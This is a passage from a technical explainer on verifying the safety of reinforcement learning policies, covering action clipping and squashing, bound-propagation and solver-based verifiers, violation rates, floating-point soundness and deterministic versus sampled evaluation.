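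When σ is constant, this is a stricter bound on the mean. When the network outputs σ, it often does so as ln σ, which makes the combined condition nonlinear. The engineer can instead prove two separate bounds, for example μ ≤ 0.8 and σ ≤ 0.085, which together keep the probability of an unsafe action below 1%. This approach may reject a safe agent whose σ exceeds its bound only where the mean is low. If there is also a lower limit, the probabilities of the two tails must add up to at most δ.

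A Gaussian distribution gives nonzero probability to every interval, however far from the mean. So, as with softmax, a sampled Gaussian action can stay within a limit with high probability but never with certainty, unless a later step restricts it.

### What clipping and squashing guarantee

Motors and joints have physical limits, so software usually forces the action into a fixed range. One way is clipping, which replaces any value beyond the range with the nearest endpoint. For a range from α to β,

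clip(a, α, β) = max(min(a, β), α).

*Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) describes how clipping a Gaussian policy's actions to a range moves all the probability outside the range to its endpoints. If the range in the speed example ends at 1.0, the robot commands exactly 1.0 in about 2.3% of decisions and never commands more.

The other common method is squashing, which passes the output through the tanh function and then rescales the result. Tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. *Sim and Real* (2021) rescales the tanh output of a robot gripper's actor to between −5 and 5 cm.

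Clipping and squashing keep every action within a fixed range for every input, whatever the network has learned and whether or not the agent samples, so no verifier is needed to establish this. But a fixed range does not enforce a limit that depends on the state. The gripper in *Sim and Real* starts 20 cm above a table, where a downward move of 5 cm is harmless. At a height of 2 cm, the same move is still within the range but would push the gripper into the table. The verifier must check whether the network avoids such moves.

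Fujita and Maeda's definition allows the clipping bounds α and β to depend on the state. If the designers can compute a correct limit for each state, clipping actions to that limit enforces it. The clip then works as a shield, and the safety guarantee depends on the designers' calculation rather than on the network.

A training penalty is weaker than either method because it discourages out-of-range actions without ruling them out. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) describes a humanoid robot whose actor has an unbounded output. The researchers clip its actions to a magnitude of 8, which guarantees that they stay within range, and add a "bounds loss" that penalises mean actions outside it.

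Engineers also have to decide whether the clip belongs to the network they verify. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats clipping as part of the environment, so the policy itself remains unbounded. This is convenient for training, but a verifier that sees only the raw output may report a speed of 1.3 that the robot could never execute. Including the clip removes such false alarms. In a ReLU network the encoding is exact:

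clip(a, α, β) = α + ReLU(a − α) − ReLU(a − β).

Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, analyse a PPO agent for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The actor outputs an unbounded mean, which the simulator clips to between −1 and 1. They include this clip as a layer of the verified network and leave out the critic. Their guarantees cover a network that approximates the controller and the robot's motion together, so they ran experiments to test how well the results carry over to the original simulator.

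Tanh is nonlinear but increasing, so engineers can remove it in the same way as softmax. When the gripper is 2 cm above the table, it must move down no more than 2 cm, so the tanh output must be at least −0.4. This is equivalent to the value before tanh being at least about −0.42, so the verifier only has to check a linear bound on that value. SAC normally samples before applying tanh, so the Gaussian condition, with its limit converted in the same way, is exact for the sampled action.

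Action limits near the ends of tanh's range need care because tanh flattens out there. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that tanh(3) is about 0.995 and that inputs of 3, 4 and 5 produce nearly identical actions. A tiny rounding error in the action limit can therefore greatly change the corresponding value before tanh. The flattening also reduces the effect of exploration noise, so the researchers clip the value before applying tanh.

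### When the mean is the unsafe action

In the speed example, the mean was safer than the sampled action, but it can also be less safe. Suppose the agent has learned that it can pass on either side of the obstacle that blocks steering values between −0.3 and 0.3. Its policy is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, centred on −0.6 and 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent that samples from this policy has about a 0.1% probability of steering into the obstacle, but one that takes the policy's mean, which is 0, steers into it every time.

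A Gaussian has one peak, but Fujita and Maeda point out that clipping can create more. With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 2 and a range from −1 to 1, the agent steers fully left in 31% of decisions and fully right in another 31%. It steers into the obstacle in about 12% of decisions, but would do so every time if it always took the mean action.

This problem can arise only when there is a gap between the safe actions. If they form one unbroken interval and the policy draws only from that interval, the mean must lie inside it. If there is a gap, the designers can replace the mean with a different deterministic action, such as the centre of the more heavily weighted Gaussian. The verifier must then check that action, and it is enough to prove that both centres avoid the obstacle, because the selected action is always one of them.

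### The post-conditions side by side

In the table below, u is the only unsafe discrete action, L is an upper limit on a continuous action, and k, δ, z and σ are defined as above. Artanh is the inverse of tanh, and for the squashed policy, L is on the scale from −1 to 1. Clipping does not change the conditions if the range of the clipped policy extends beyond L. The sampled version of a value-based agent is epsilon-greedy, which gives each non-greedy action a probability of ε/k.

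| Agent type | Network output | Deterministic action | Post-condition for the deterministic policy | Post-condition for the sampled policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based (DDQN) | One Q-value per action | Highest Q-value | Some action's Q-value exceeds that of u | The same, with ε/k ≤ δ |
| Softmax policy (REINFORCE, PPO) | One logit per action | Highest logit | Some action's logit exceeds that of u | Some logit exceeds that of u by at least ln((1 − δ)/δ) (sufficient) |
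| Deterministic actor (DDPG, TD3) | The action | The output itself | Output ≤ L | With Gaussian noise added: output + zσ ≤ L |
| Gaussian policy (PPO) | Mean μ, sometimes also σ | μ | μ ≤ L | μ + zσ ≤ L |
| Squashed Gaussian policy (SAC) | μ and σ before tanh | tanh(μ) | μ ≤ artanh(L) | μ + zσ ≤ artanh(L) |

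## How does a verifier test the check over a whole region of states?

Even a small box of inputs contains far too many points to test one at a time, and testing a sample can miss a narrow unsafe area, so a verifier has to check the whole box at once. It can calculate limits that the outputs never exceed anywhere in the box, or it can search systematically for a counterexample. Most current tools do both.

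### Interval propagation by hand

Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and a single hidden neuron h:

h = ReLU(x), forward = h, left = h + 0.5.

Left always scores 0.5 more than forward, so the robot never drives forward. Interval propagation, the simplest way to look for a proof, goes through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. Since x lies between 0 and 1, h does too. The score for forward is therefore in [0, 1] and the score for left is in [0.5, 1.5]. These intervals overlap, so they don't show which action scores higher.

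The verifier can cut the input range into pieces and repeat the calculation for each one:

| Input x | Forward | Left | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] | Overlap |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | Touch at 0.5 |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [1, 1.5] | Touch at 1 |
| [0, 0.25] | [0, 0.25] | [0.5, 0.75] | Left higher |
| [0.25, 0.5] | [0.25, 0.5] | [0.75, 1] | Left higher |
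| [0.5, 0.75] | [0.5, 0.75] | [1, 1.25] | Left higher |
| [0.75, 1] | [0.75, 1] | [1.25, 1.5] | Left higher |

Halving the range makes the intervals touch. The bounds then rule out forward scoring higher than left but still allow a tie, which would violate the strict inequality. Quartering the range leaves a gap of 0.25 between the intervals in every piece, which proves the property.

Bounding the score difference, as in the earlier example, proves it without any splitting, because the h terms cancel and leave exactly 0.5.

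The same rules apply to larger networks. A positive weight multiplies both ends of an interval, and a negative weight also swaps them, so −2 times [0, 1] gives [−2, 0]. The verifier adds up the lower ends and the upper ends separately and then adds the bias. ReLU replaces any negative end with 0. This method is quick, but it treats a neuron's inputs as if they could vary independently, which makes the intervals too wide. In a small example from Corsi and colleagues, the first pass gives an output range of [6, 56], and halving the range of one input narrows it to [8, 54].

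Splitting soon takes a lot of computation. Cutting one input's range into quarters gives four pieces, but doing the same for all 12 inputs of a navigation network from one study would give 4¹², or about 16.8 million. Tools therefore split only the pieces they have not yet shown to be safe or unsafe.

### Proof, violation or "unknown"

The reachable set is the set of outputs the network produces for inputs in the box. Interval propagation usually gives a larger set, called an over-approximation, that also includes outputs no input in the box produces. In the example, the first pass allows forward = 1 together with left = 0.5, although left is always 1.5 when forward is 1.

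An over-approximation proves the property if it contains only safe outputs, because it includes every output the network can produce from the box. If it contains only unsafe outputs, every input in the box is a counterexample. If it contains both, the answer is "unknown", because the network may never produce the unsafe ones. The verifier then has to tighten the bounds or split the box. It can also run the network on a few inputs to look for a real counterexample.

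### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

Bounding the difference in the last layer is not always enough. Let x range from −1 to 1, with

h = ReLU(x), forward = 0.5x, left = h + 0.2.

The difference, left − forward, is h − 0.5x + 0.2. Interval propagation bounds h within [0, 1] and −0.5x within [−0.5, 0.5], which gives a lower bound of −0.3 on the difference. The true minimum is 0.2, at x = 0.

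Linear relaxation gets closer because it keeps the connection between h and x. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one below it and one above. For a neuron whose input z ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

With α = 0.5, h is at least 0.5x, so the difference is at least 0.5x − 0.5x + 0.2 = 0.2, which proves the property. With α = 0, the lower bound is 0.2 − 0.5x, which falls to −0.3 at x = 1 and so doesn't prove it. Verifiers therefore adjust α to make the lower bound as high as possible.

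If the best lines still don't settle the answer, the verifier splits the problem and calculates new bounds for each part, a method called branch and bound. The split can divide the input range, as in the first example, or separate the two cases of a single ReLU. When x is at least 0, h equals x and the difference is 0.5x + 0.2. When x is at most 0, h is 0 and the difference is 0.2 − 0.5x. Both formulas are exact, so the difference is never less than 0.2. The verifier discards each part once it has proved the check there, and it stops if it finds a real counterexample.

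α,β-CROWN is a leading tool of this kind. The α in its name refers to the adjustable slopes, and the β to multipliers that carry the conditions from each split, such as x ≥ 0, into the bounds. The calculation consists mostly of matrix operations, so it runs well on graphics processors (GPUs). Marzari and colleagues class the tool as sound, but say that methods of this type are complete only when they branch exhaustively or use a linear programming solver.

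### SMT and mixed-integer solvers

Exact solvers describe the network as constraints, add the negated property and look for a solution. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine arithmetic with logical reasoning about separate cases. *Reluplex* and its successor, Marabou, build on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. *Reluplex* starts from values that satisfy the linear constraints but may violate some of the ReLUs, tries to repair the violations, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs keep failing.

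Mixed-integer programming gives each undecided ReLU a switch q that is either 0 or 1. For h = ReLU(z), with z between l and u, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uq, h ≤ z − l(1 − q).

The constraints force h to equal z when q is 1 and to equal 0 when q is 0. This encoding is exact, but the solver may have to try many combinations of switches.

Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds throughout the box. If the solver times out, the property is neither proved nor disproved, even if the solver has searched for hours without finding a violation.

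### Why verification is hard

*Reluplex* also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every 3-SAT problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

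Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show how to turn such a list into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The condition "A or not B or C" becomes the neuron

c = ReLU(B − A − C),

which is 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. A second group of neurons computes a penalty for each input x:

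x − ReLU(2x − 1).

The penalty is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive for anything in between.

With a small change, the construction applies to a robot with two actions, left and forward. Left always scores 1, and forward scores 1 minus the sum of the condition neurons' outputs and the penalties. Forward can reach 1 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition is true. So the claim "left always scores higher than forward" is false exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, and a verifier that could always check this claim quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

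The penalty replaces a faulty step in the earlier published proof. Manino and colleagues point out that the formula in that step was meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but every value between 0 and 1 satisfies it. The hardness result still holds with their correction.

The result describes the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. A network with 32 ReLUs has up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of active and inactive neurons. Amir and colleagues verified Turtlebot networks of this size, and most of their single-decision queries finished within seconds.

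### A complete verifier on 780 robot policies

That study used Marabou on the 780 agents described earlier, treating each agent as deterministic. Besides the property for an obstacle straight ahead, the researchers checked two properties that forbid driving forward when an obstacle is slightly to the left or right.

Three further properties concern loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever. The query for each property contains one copy of the network for each step. The robot turns by 30°, which is also the angle between neighbouring lidar beams, so each turn shifts six of the seven readings by one place. The verifier looks for a case where the robot turns right and then left, or turns 12 times in the same direction, and returns to its original readings. A deterministic policy would then repeat the same turns forever, though a policy that samples its actions could leave the loop by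 chance.

The table gives the number of agents, out of 260 per algorithm, for which Marabou found a violation.

| Property | DDQN | REINFORCE | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead, to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Obstacle ahead, to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Right–left loop | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circle to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Full circle to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

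Of the 780 agents, 752 violated at least one collision property, including every DDQN agent. Only two agents, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. The more cautious of the two never drove towards an obstacle less than 0.88 metres ahead, whereas the other would drive towards one slightly over 0.42 metres ahead.

The low numbers for full circles are partly due to unanswered queries. About 10% of all queries reached the 12-hour time limit, and all of these involved 12 steps. For DDQN agents circling to the left, Marabou found 56 violations and 77 proofs, which leaves 127 agents without an answer.

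A gradient attack, which starts from one input and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score of the unsafe action, found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that Marabou found. The attack started only from the centre of each box and took 40 steps, so a more thorough one might have found more. But no attack of this kind can prove that a property holds, however long it runs.

### How much of the region fails?

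When almost every agent fails, a yes-or-no answer barely separates good agents from bad ones. ProVe, Corsi and colleagues' tool, was an early attempt to measure how much of the box fails. It runs interval propagation on many pieces of the box in parallel on a GPU. It marks a piece as safe if interval propagation proves that the property holds throughout, and as violating if it proves that every input in the piece breaks the property. ProVe splits the remaining pieces again, down to a minimum step, which the researchers set to the precision of the lidar in their navigation task. The violation rate is the share of the box that the violating pieces cover.

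ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total on 15 ACAS Xu properties, while Neurify, an earlier tool based on linear relaxation, took 25,527. ProVe was about 22 times faster overall, but a single property took up three quarters of Neurify's time. Without that property, ProVe was about 7.5 times faster. Neurify was faster on four of the easier properties.

Corsi and colleagues selected six aircraft-advisory networks that all achieved the maximum reward but had very different violation rates. They checked two properties: never turn left when another aircraft is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right. As the violation rate fell from about 50% to about 5%, the collision rate fell from 14.21% to 0.72%.

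The researchers calculated these collision rates by comparing each network's choices with the correct actions in a dataset of dangerous encounters, not by simulating flights. The properties and the dataset both test whether the network turns the right way, so the violation and collision rates should correlate somewhat. The result, from only six selected networks, supports ranking agents with equal rewards by violation rate, but it does not show how to convert a violation rate into a collision rate.

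In the robot experiments, the violation rate also changed during training in ways the success rate did not reflect. Early on, agents violated few properties because they mostly stayed in one place. Later, some became less safe while their success rate stayed high, which the researchers attribute to agents learning shorter but riskier routes.

### Volume is not visit frequency

Corsi and colleagues also claim that the violation rate is an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. Their evidence comes from CartPole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. Over 10,000 episodes, the agent rarely entered the states that violated the safety property. This result is plausible because a trained agent usually keeps the pole near upright and has had little practice in other states, but it covers only one agent in one environment and does not establish a bound.

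The claim is false in general. Suppose a robot makes the unsafe choice to drive forward at 1% of the inputs in a box, all of them with an obstacle very close on one side, so its violation rate is 1%. If the robot works in a narrow corridor and half of its visits to the box fall in that 1%, it makes the unsafe choice half the time it enters the box.

A valid bound needs information about where the robot goes. If it visits no part of the violating region more than c times as often as that part's volume would suggest, then

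probability of a violation per visit to the box ≤ c × violation rate.

In the corridor example, c is 50. The claim by Corsi and colleagues amounts to assuming that c is at most 1.

The violation rate also depends on how engineers scale the inputs. If a robot fails whenever a distance x, between 0 and 1, is below 0.1, its violation rate is 10%. If the engineers instead give an equivalent network x² as its input, the robot behaves exactly as before, but it now fails when the input is below 0.01, so the rate drops to 1%.

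### Listing the unsafe regions

Engineers may want to know where the policy fails as well as how much of the box is unsafe, so that they can collect more training data in the unsafe regions or build a shield. An exact method divides the box into regions where the network is linear and calculates the unsafe part of each. The number of regions can grow exponentially, and Marzari and colleagues report that exact enumeration is #P-hard. Counting all the solutions to a 3-SAT problem is also #P-hard, and appears to be considerably harder than finding one.

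Their survey compares exact enumeration with three approximate methods. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds, while the approximate methods found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 to 12.8 seconds. The table shows how much of the unsafe region each method covered and how long it took.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
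| CartPole | 75.5%, 32.4 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1%, 85.4 s | 76.5%, 12.2 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

PREMAP had no approximation error, while the other two tools, which give probabilistic guarantees, had errors of up to 0.5%. All three missed a substantial part of the unsafe region, up to a quarter on some tasks. Inputs outside the listed regions may therefore be unsafe, and a shield built from such a list would let some unsafe actions through.

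The survey also compares tools that look for a single proof or counterexample. Many of them took similar times on an ACAS Xu property. On the reinforcement learning tasks, bound-propagation tools outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled particularly well. These benchmarks test whether sensor noise can change the action of a fully connected ReLU network, so their boxes are typically small. A property such as "never drive forward when a wall is ahead" covers a much larger box, in which more ReLUs can switch between their two cases and linear relaxation is less precise, so the tools may rank differently there.

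### Probabilistic bounds over inputs

A verifier can also save time by accepting a small chance of error. The simplest way is to run the network on inputs drawn at random from the box. If a share r of the box is unsafe, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.1% and n = 6,905, this is just under 0.1%. So if 6,905 samples produce no violation, the engineer can say with 99.9% confidence that less than 0.1% of the box is unsafe.

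More advanced methods combine probabilistic reasoning with calculated bounds. Early examples assumed a particular kind of input noise or dealt mainly with classifiers. According to Marzari and colleagues, the newer PT-LiRPA adds probabilistic reasoning to linear relaxation and bounds the probability of an unsafe action within a region without assuming a specific noise model. This lets it handle larger policies than exact methods can, but a "safe" result holds only with high probability.

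Like the violation rate, this probability concerns the choice of inputs and is separate from the tolerance δ for a sampling policy. Such a result does not rule out counterexamples, so it does not show that the agent never selects the action.

### From real numbers to floating point

A proof normally treats the network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after almost every operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit.

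Rounding can also break mathematical properties that verifiers rely on. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), which never decreases as x increases in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a very slightly larger x. Removing an increasing function such as tanh before verification therefore exactly preserves the order of values only in real arithmetic.

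*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented efficient ways to find cases in which two verifiers were unsound. More recently, *No Soundness in the Real World* distinguished theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it actually runs. It tested ten verifier set-ups, including versions of β-CROWN, on networks made to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and found that none was practically sound. Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this, because the proof would still describe a different calculation from the one the robot performs.

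These networks were deliberately manipulated, so the result does not show how often ordinary networks are affected. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) provides some evidence by searching for false certificates in three normally trained image classifiers. A certificate is false when a verifier working in real arithmetic guarantees that no small change to an image alters its classification, but such a change does alter the 32-bit network's answer. He found none among the test images at the usual size of change. False certificates did exist for other inputs, but only for changes of about two millionths or less.

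Murray also found false certificates at the usual sizes when he assumed that an attacker could choose the weights. They affected 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images in three manipulated classifiers, which were almost as accurate as the originals. The search was incomplete, so the true figures may be higher. For a team that trains its own robot, ordinary rounding is probably a minor risk compared with a badly chosen pre-condition. The risk is greater if the network comes from someone the team does not trust.

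One remedy is to require a lead large enough to absorb the rounding. *TAO* (2025) gives a standard bound for adding n numbers x₁ to xₙ:

error ≤ (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit arithmetic. An output of the Turtlebot network is a sum of 17 terms, 16 weighted values and a bias. If their absolute values add up to 10, the error from the additions is at most about 0.00001. The multiplications and the earlier layers add errors of their own. If E bounds the total error in every score throughout the box, then an exact lead of more than 2E guarantees that the computed scores have the same order.

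A fixed margin such as 0.01 is therefore usually generous, but it doesn't prove anything unless someone also calculates E. If the 17 terms nearly cancel but their absolute values add up to 10 million, the bound on the rounding error from the additions alone is about 9.5. Murray's certifier calculates such a bound for the whole network and adds it to the lead it requires. It rejected every false certificate he had found and took only milliseconds per input. It covers fully connected classifiers, and Murray tested it on images and tabular data rather than on reinforcement learning agents.

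Engineers can also reproduce the robot's arithmetic in the verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval propagation is practically sound if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed network. This is realistic for a small controller that always calculates in the same order, but much harder on a GPU, where the order can vary between runs.

Verifying the program code would account for these details, but current tools are not ready for it. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small neural network programs, 296 of them from reinforcement learning. On average, the verifiers answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest.

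## Why does training explore at random while evaluation is deterministic?

Proofs about trained agents usually assume that the agent takes its highest-scoring action, or the mean of its action distribution. Agents seldom act that way during training. An agent learns how good an action is by taking it, so training uses randomness to include actions that the network currently ranks low. Engineers often switch this randomness off after training. They have good reasons to, but doing so is only a convention, and it replaces a policy-gradient agent's trained policy with a different one.

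### What an agent learns from random actions

Suppose a value-based robot estimates the value of turning left at 3 and turning right at 2, but the true value of turning right is 5. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would keep turning left and never get the experience that would correct the mistake, so it has to turn right from time to time.

The robot can still learn about its greedy policy while taking these random actions. Each update in Q-learning, the method behind the Atari-playing deep Q-network (DQN), is calculated as if the agent will take the highest-valued action from the next step onwards.

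A policy-gradient agent depends on randomness more directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that its training signal is the long-term return of the actions it samples, not a label that marks the correct action. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, give the most common estimate of the gradient:

ĝ = average over t of [ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) × Âₜ ]

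- θ stands for the network's weights, and ĝ is the direction in which training changes them.
- πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it actually drew at step t.
- ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest.
- Âₜ, the estimated advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than the critic's estimate for that state. If it is negative, the update makes the action less likely.
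- The average covers a batch of steps in which the agent sampled its own actions.

For a softmax policy, the derivative of the drawn action's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability, and with respect to each other logit it is minus that other action's probability. The robot with logits 1, 3 and 2 drives forward with probability 0.09, turns left with 0.67 and turns right with 0.24. If it draws left and the advantage is 1, the gradient is +0.33 for the left logit, −0.09 for forward and −0.24 for right.

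Forward becomes less likely only because left becomes more likely. The update would be the same if driving forward were harmless, or even the best choice. If the robot samples forward instead, hits the wall and gets an advantage of −5, the gradient is −4.55 for forward, +3.33 for left and +1.22 for right. Only this second update contains information about driving forward. If the policy gave left a probability of exactly 1, every derivative would be zero and learning in that state would stop.

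A robot that learns from reward alone has to drive at walls before it can learn not to, unless the designers restrict its exploration. This is one reason to train in simulation.

### How much randomness, and for how long

Value-based agents usually get their randomness from a rule outside the network. Under epsilon-greedy selection with k actions, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε + ε/k and each other action with probability ε/k. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, these probabilities are 93.3% and 3.3%. The robot therefore drives forward at the wall in about one decision in 30, however low its Q-value for forward is and however long it trains.

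If m actions are unsafe and none of them is greedy, the probability of choosing an unsafe action is mε/k. If the random draw left out the greedy action, each of the others would have a probability of ε/(k − 1), or 5% for the robot. Designers usually start with a large ε and lower it during training. When the draw includes all three actions, each has a probability of at least 33% if ε is 1 and at least 0.33% if ε is 0.01.

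A policy-gradient agent explores by sampling from its own distribution. The distribution tends to narrow as some actions earn more than others, and it may narrow before the agent has tried enough alternatives. An entropy bonus slows this down by rewarding spread-out distributions. Entropy is

S = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), where the sum runs over all actions a.

Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. The robot's entropy is 0.83, out of a maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10. In their Atari experiments, Schulman and colleagues added an entropy bonus of 0.01 times the entropy to the training objective, but they used no bonus when comparing PPO variants on simulated robots. Unlike ε/k, an entropy bonus sets no fixed minimum probability, so the probability of driving forward can become very small, though softmax never makes it zero.

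Soft actor-critic (SAC) makes entropy part of the main objective, so the size of the rewards controls how much the policy explores. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) reports that small rewards left the policy almost uniform and unable to learn the task. With large rewards, the policy learned quickly at first but then became nearly deterministic and settled on a poor solution.

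For continuous actions, the standard deviation σ of the Gaussian determines how much the agent explores. For their simulated humanoids, Schulman and colleagues lowered ln σ steadily from −0.7 to −1.6, which takes σ from about 0.50 to 0.20. With these values, the earlier robot, which has a mean speed of 0.8 and a limit of 1.0, would have a 34% chance of exceeding the limit at the start of training and a 16% chance at the end.

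Training can also add noise to the network's weights instead of its actions. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi et al., 2024) analyses both methods. With noisy weights, the agent draws a new set of weights at the start of each run and then acts deterministically until the run ends. A proof about the original network would not automatically apply to any of these runs, because each one uses different weights.

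### Why engineers switch the randomness off

An epsilon-greedy robot can hit a wall because its network ranks the actions badly or because of an unlucky random draw, so its score reflects both causes. With ε set to zero, the score depends only on what the network has learned and on the environment.

Switching off the randomness can also reduce the variation between runs. Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, ran PPO agents on the Atari game Pong. The agents got the maximum score of 21 in every episode with greedy actions, but averaged 20.84 when they sampled their actions, with a lowest score of 14. If the environment is deterministic too, engineers can replay a failure exactly by starting from the same state. Montenegro and colleagues argue that random policies typically don't meet the standards for reliability, safety and traceability in applications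 such as autonomous driving and industrial plants.

A deterministic policy also suits verification tools, which are designed for functions that give one action for each state. Verifying a policy that samples its actions requires bounds on probabilities. For example, Zangooei and colleagues limited their first study mainly to agents that take the highest-scoring action.

Finally, the deterministic version of the policy may perform better. *Soft Actor-Critic* found that taking the mean action generally earned a higher return on Ant than sampling actions did.

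### A convention with exceptions

The original papers evaluate agents differently. Jang and colleagues report that early work on DQN kept a small ε, such as 0.05, during evaluation to stop agents from repeating the same cycle forever. In a game with four actions, an ε of 0.05 gives each non-greedy action a 1.25% probability. Later work mostly set ε to zero.

Schulman and colleagues scored PPO by its average reward over the last 100 episodes of training, so the scores come from sampled actions and a policy that was still changing between updates. *Soft Actor-Critic* evaluated SAC with the mean action and turned off exploration noise for PPO and DDPG, but left it on for soft Q-learning. PPO's scores in the two papers therefore come from different rules for selecting actions.

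On some benchmarks, sampling is the norm during evaluation. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) checked the code of 12 projects that use ProcGen, a set of games with program-generated levels. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and all 11 sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents. In nine, the evaluation code did not specify how to choose actions, so the rule came from a default setting or from the training code. One of the other projects sampled for PPO but took the greedy action for DQN. Keshari also warns that an evaluation labeled deterministic in the code can still sample at every step, so the only reliable check is to read how the code selects actions.

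Library defaults can cause the same confusion. Montenegro and colleagues cite Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, as an example of switching off the noise after training. The library's function for choosing an action has a "deterministic" option. When it is on, a softmax policy returns its most probable action, a Gaussian policy returns its mean, and DQN returns the action with the highest Q-value. The option is off by default in that function but on in the library's evaluation function, so an engineer who keeps both defaults will evaluate the deterministic policy and then deploy the stochastic one.

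Some evaluation rules described as deterministic still involve chance. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024) trains a stochastic policy and, for evaluation, draws ten actions from it and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The paper compares this to the common practice of evaluating a deterministic policy. Because the ten actions are drawn at random, the same state can lead to different choices, so a verifier cannot treat the chosen action as a function of the state.

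### When the best policy is random

Bacci and Parker list several reasons to keep a random policy after training, such as facing an opponent or having only partial information about the state. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat any player who always makes the same choice, so the safest strategy is to choose at random, picking each option a third of the time.

Partial information can have a similar effect without any opponent. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of three cells with the goal in the middle. The two end cells look the same to its sensors, but it has to move right from one and left from the other. A deterministic policy without memory must choose the same direction in both. If it always moves right, it reaches the goal from the left-hand cell but pushes against the end wall forever from the right-hand one. A robot that chooses each direction half the time reaches the goal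 from either cell in two steps on average. A little randomness would also usually free a Turtlebot agent from the endless right–left loop described earlier.

### Measured differences

Jang and colleagues trained 40 PPO agents, five for each of eight Atari games, and tested each for 100 episodes under 11 selection rules. Some rules divide the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely actions even more likely. At T = 0.5, the robot's probability of driving forward would fall from 9% to 1.6%. The table shows the average scores.

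| Game | Greedy | Sampled (T = 1) | Best rule tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 1,056 | 1,106 (T = 0.5) |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 96.6 | 98.2 (greedy) |
| Breakout | 154 | 205 | 242 (T = 0.5) |
| Enduro | 775 | 678 | 787 (T = 0.1) |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.1 (least likely action removed) |
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,803 | 13,740 | 31,318 (T = 0.1) |
| Pong | 21.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 (greedy) |
| Qbert | 3,894 | 2,405 | 3,894 (greedy) |

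The researchers conclude that some randomness beats the greedy policy in five of the eight games. This comparison favours randomness because it compares one greedy rule with the best of ten alternatives. Some of the differences are also small. The greedy policy outscored plain sampling in five games. The large gain in Kung-Fu Master at T = 0.1, where the policy is close to greedy, fits the idea that a little randomness frees agents from loops, but the study did not test this.

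Jang and colleagues also try to explain why too much randomness lowers scores. When agents took actions they had given a low probability, the outcome was often worse than the critic had predicted. They take this as evidence that the critic overestimates the value of situations that were rare in training.

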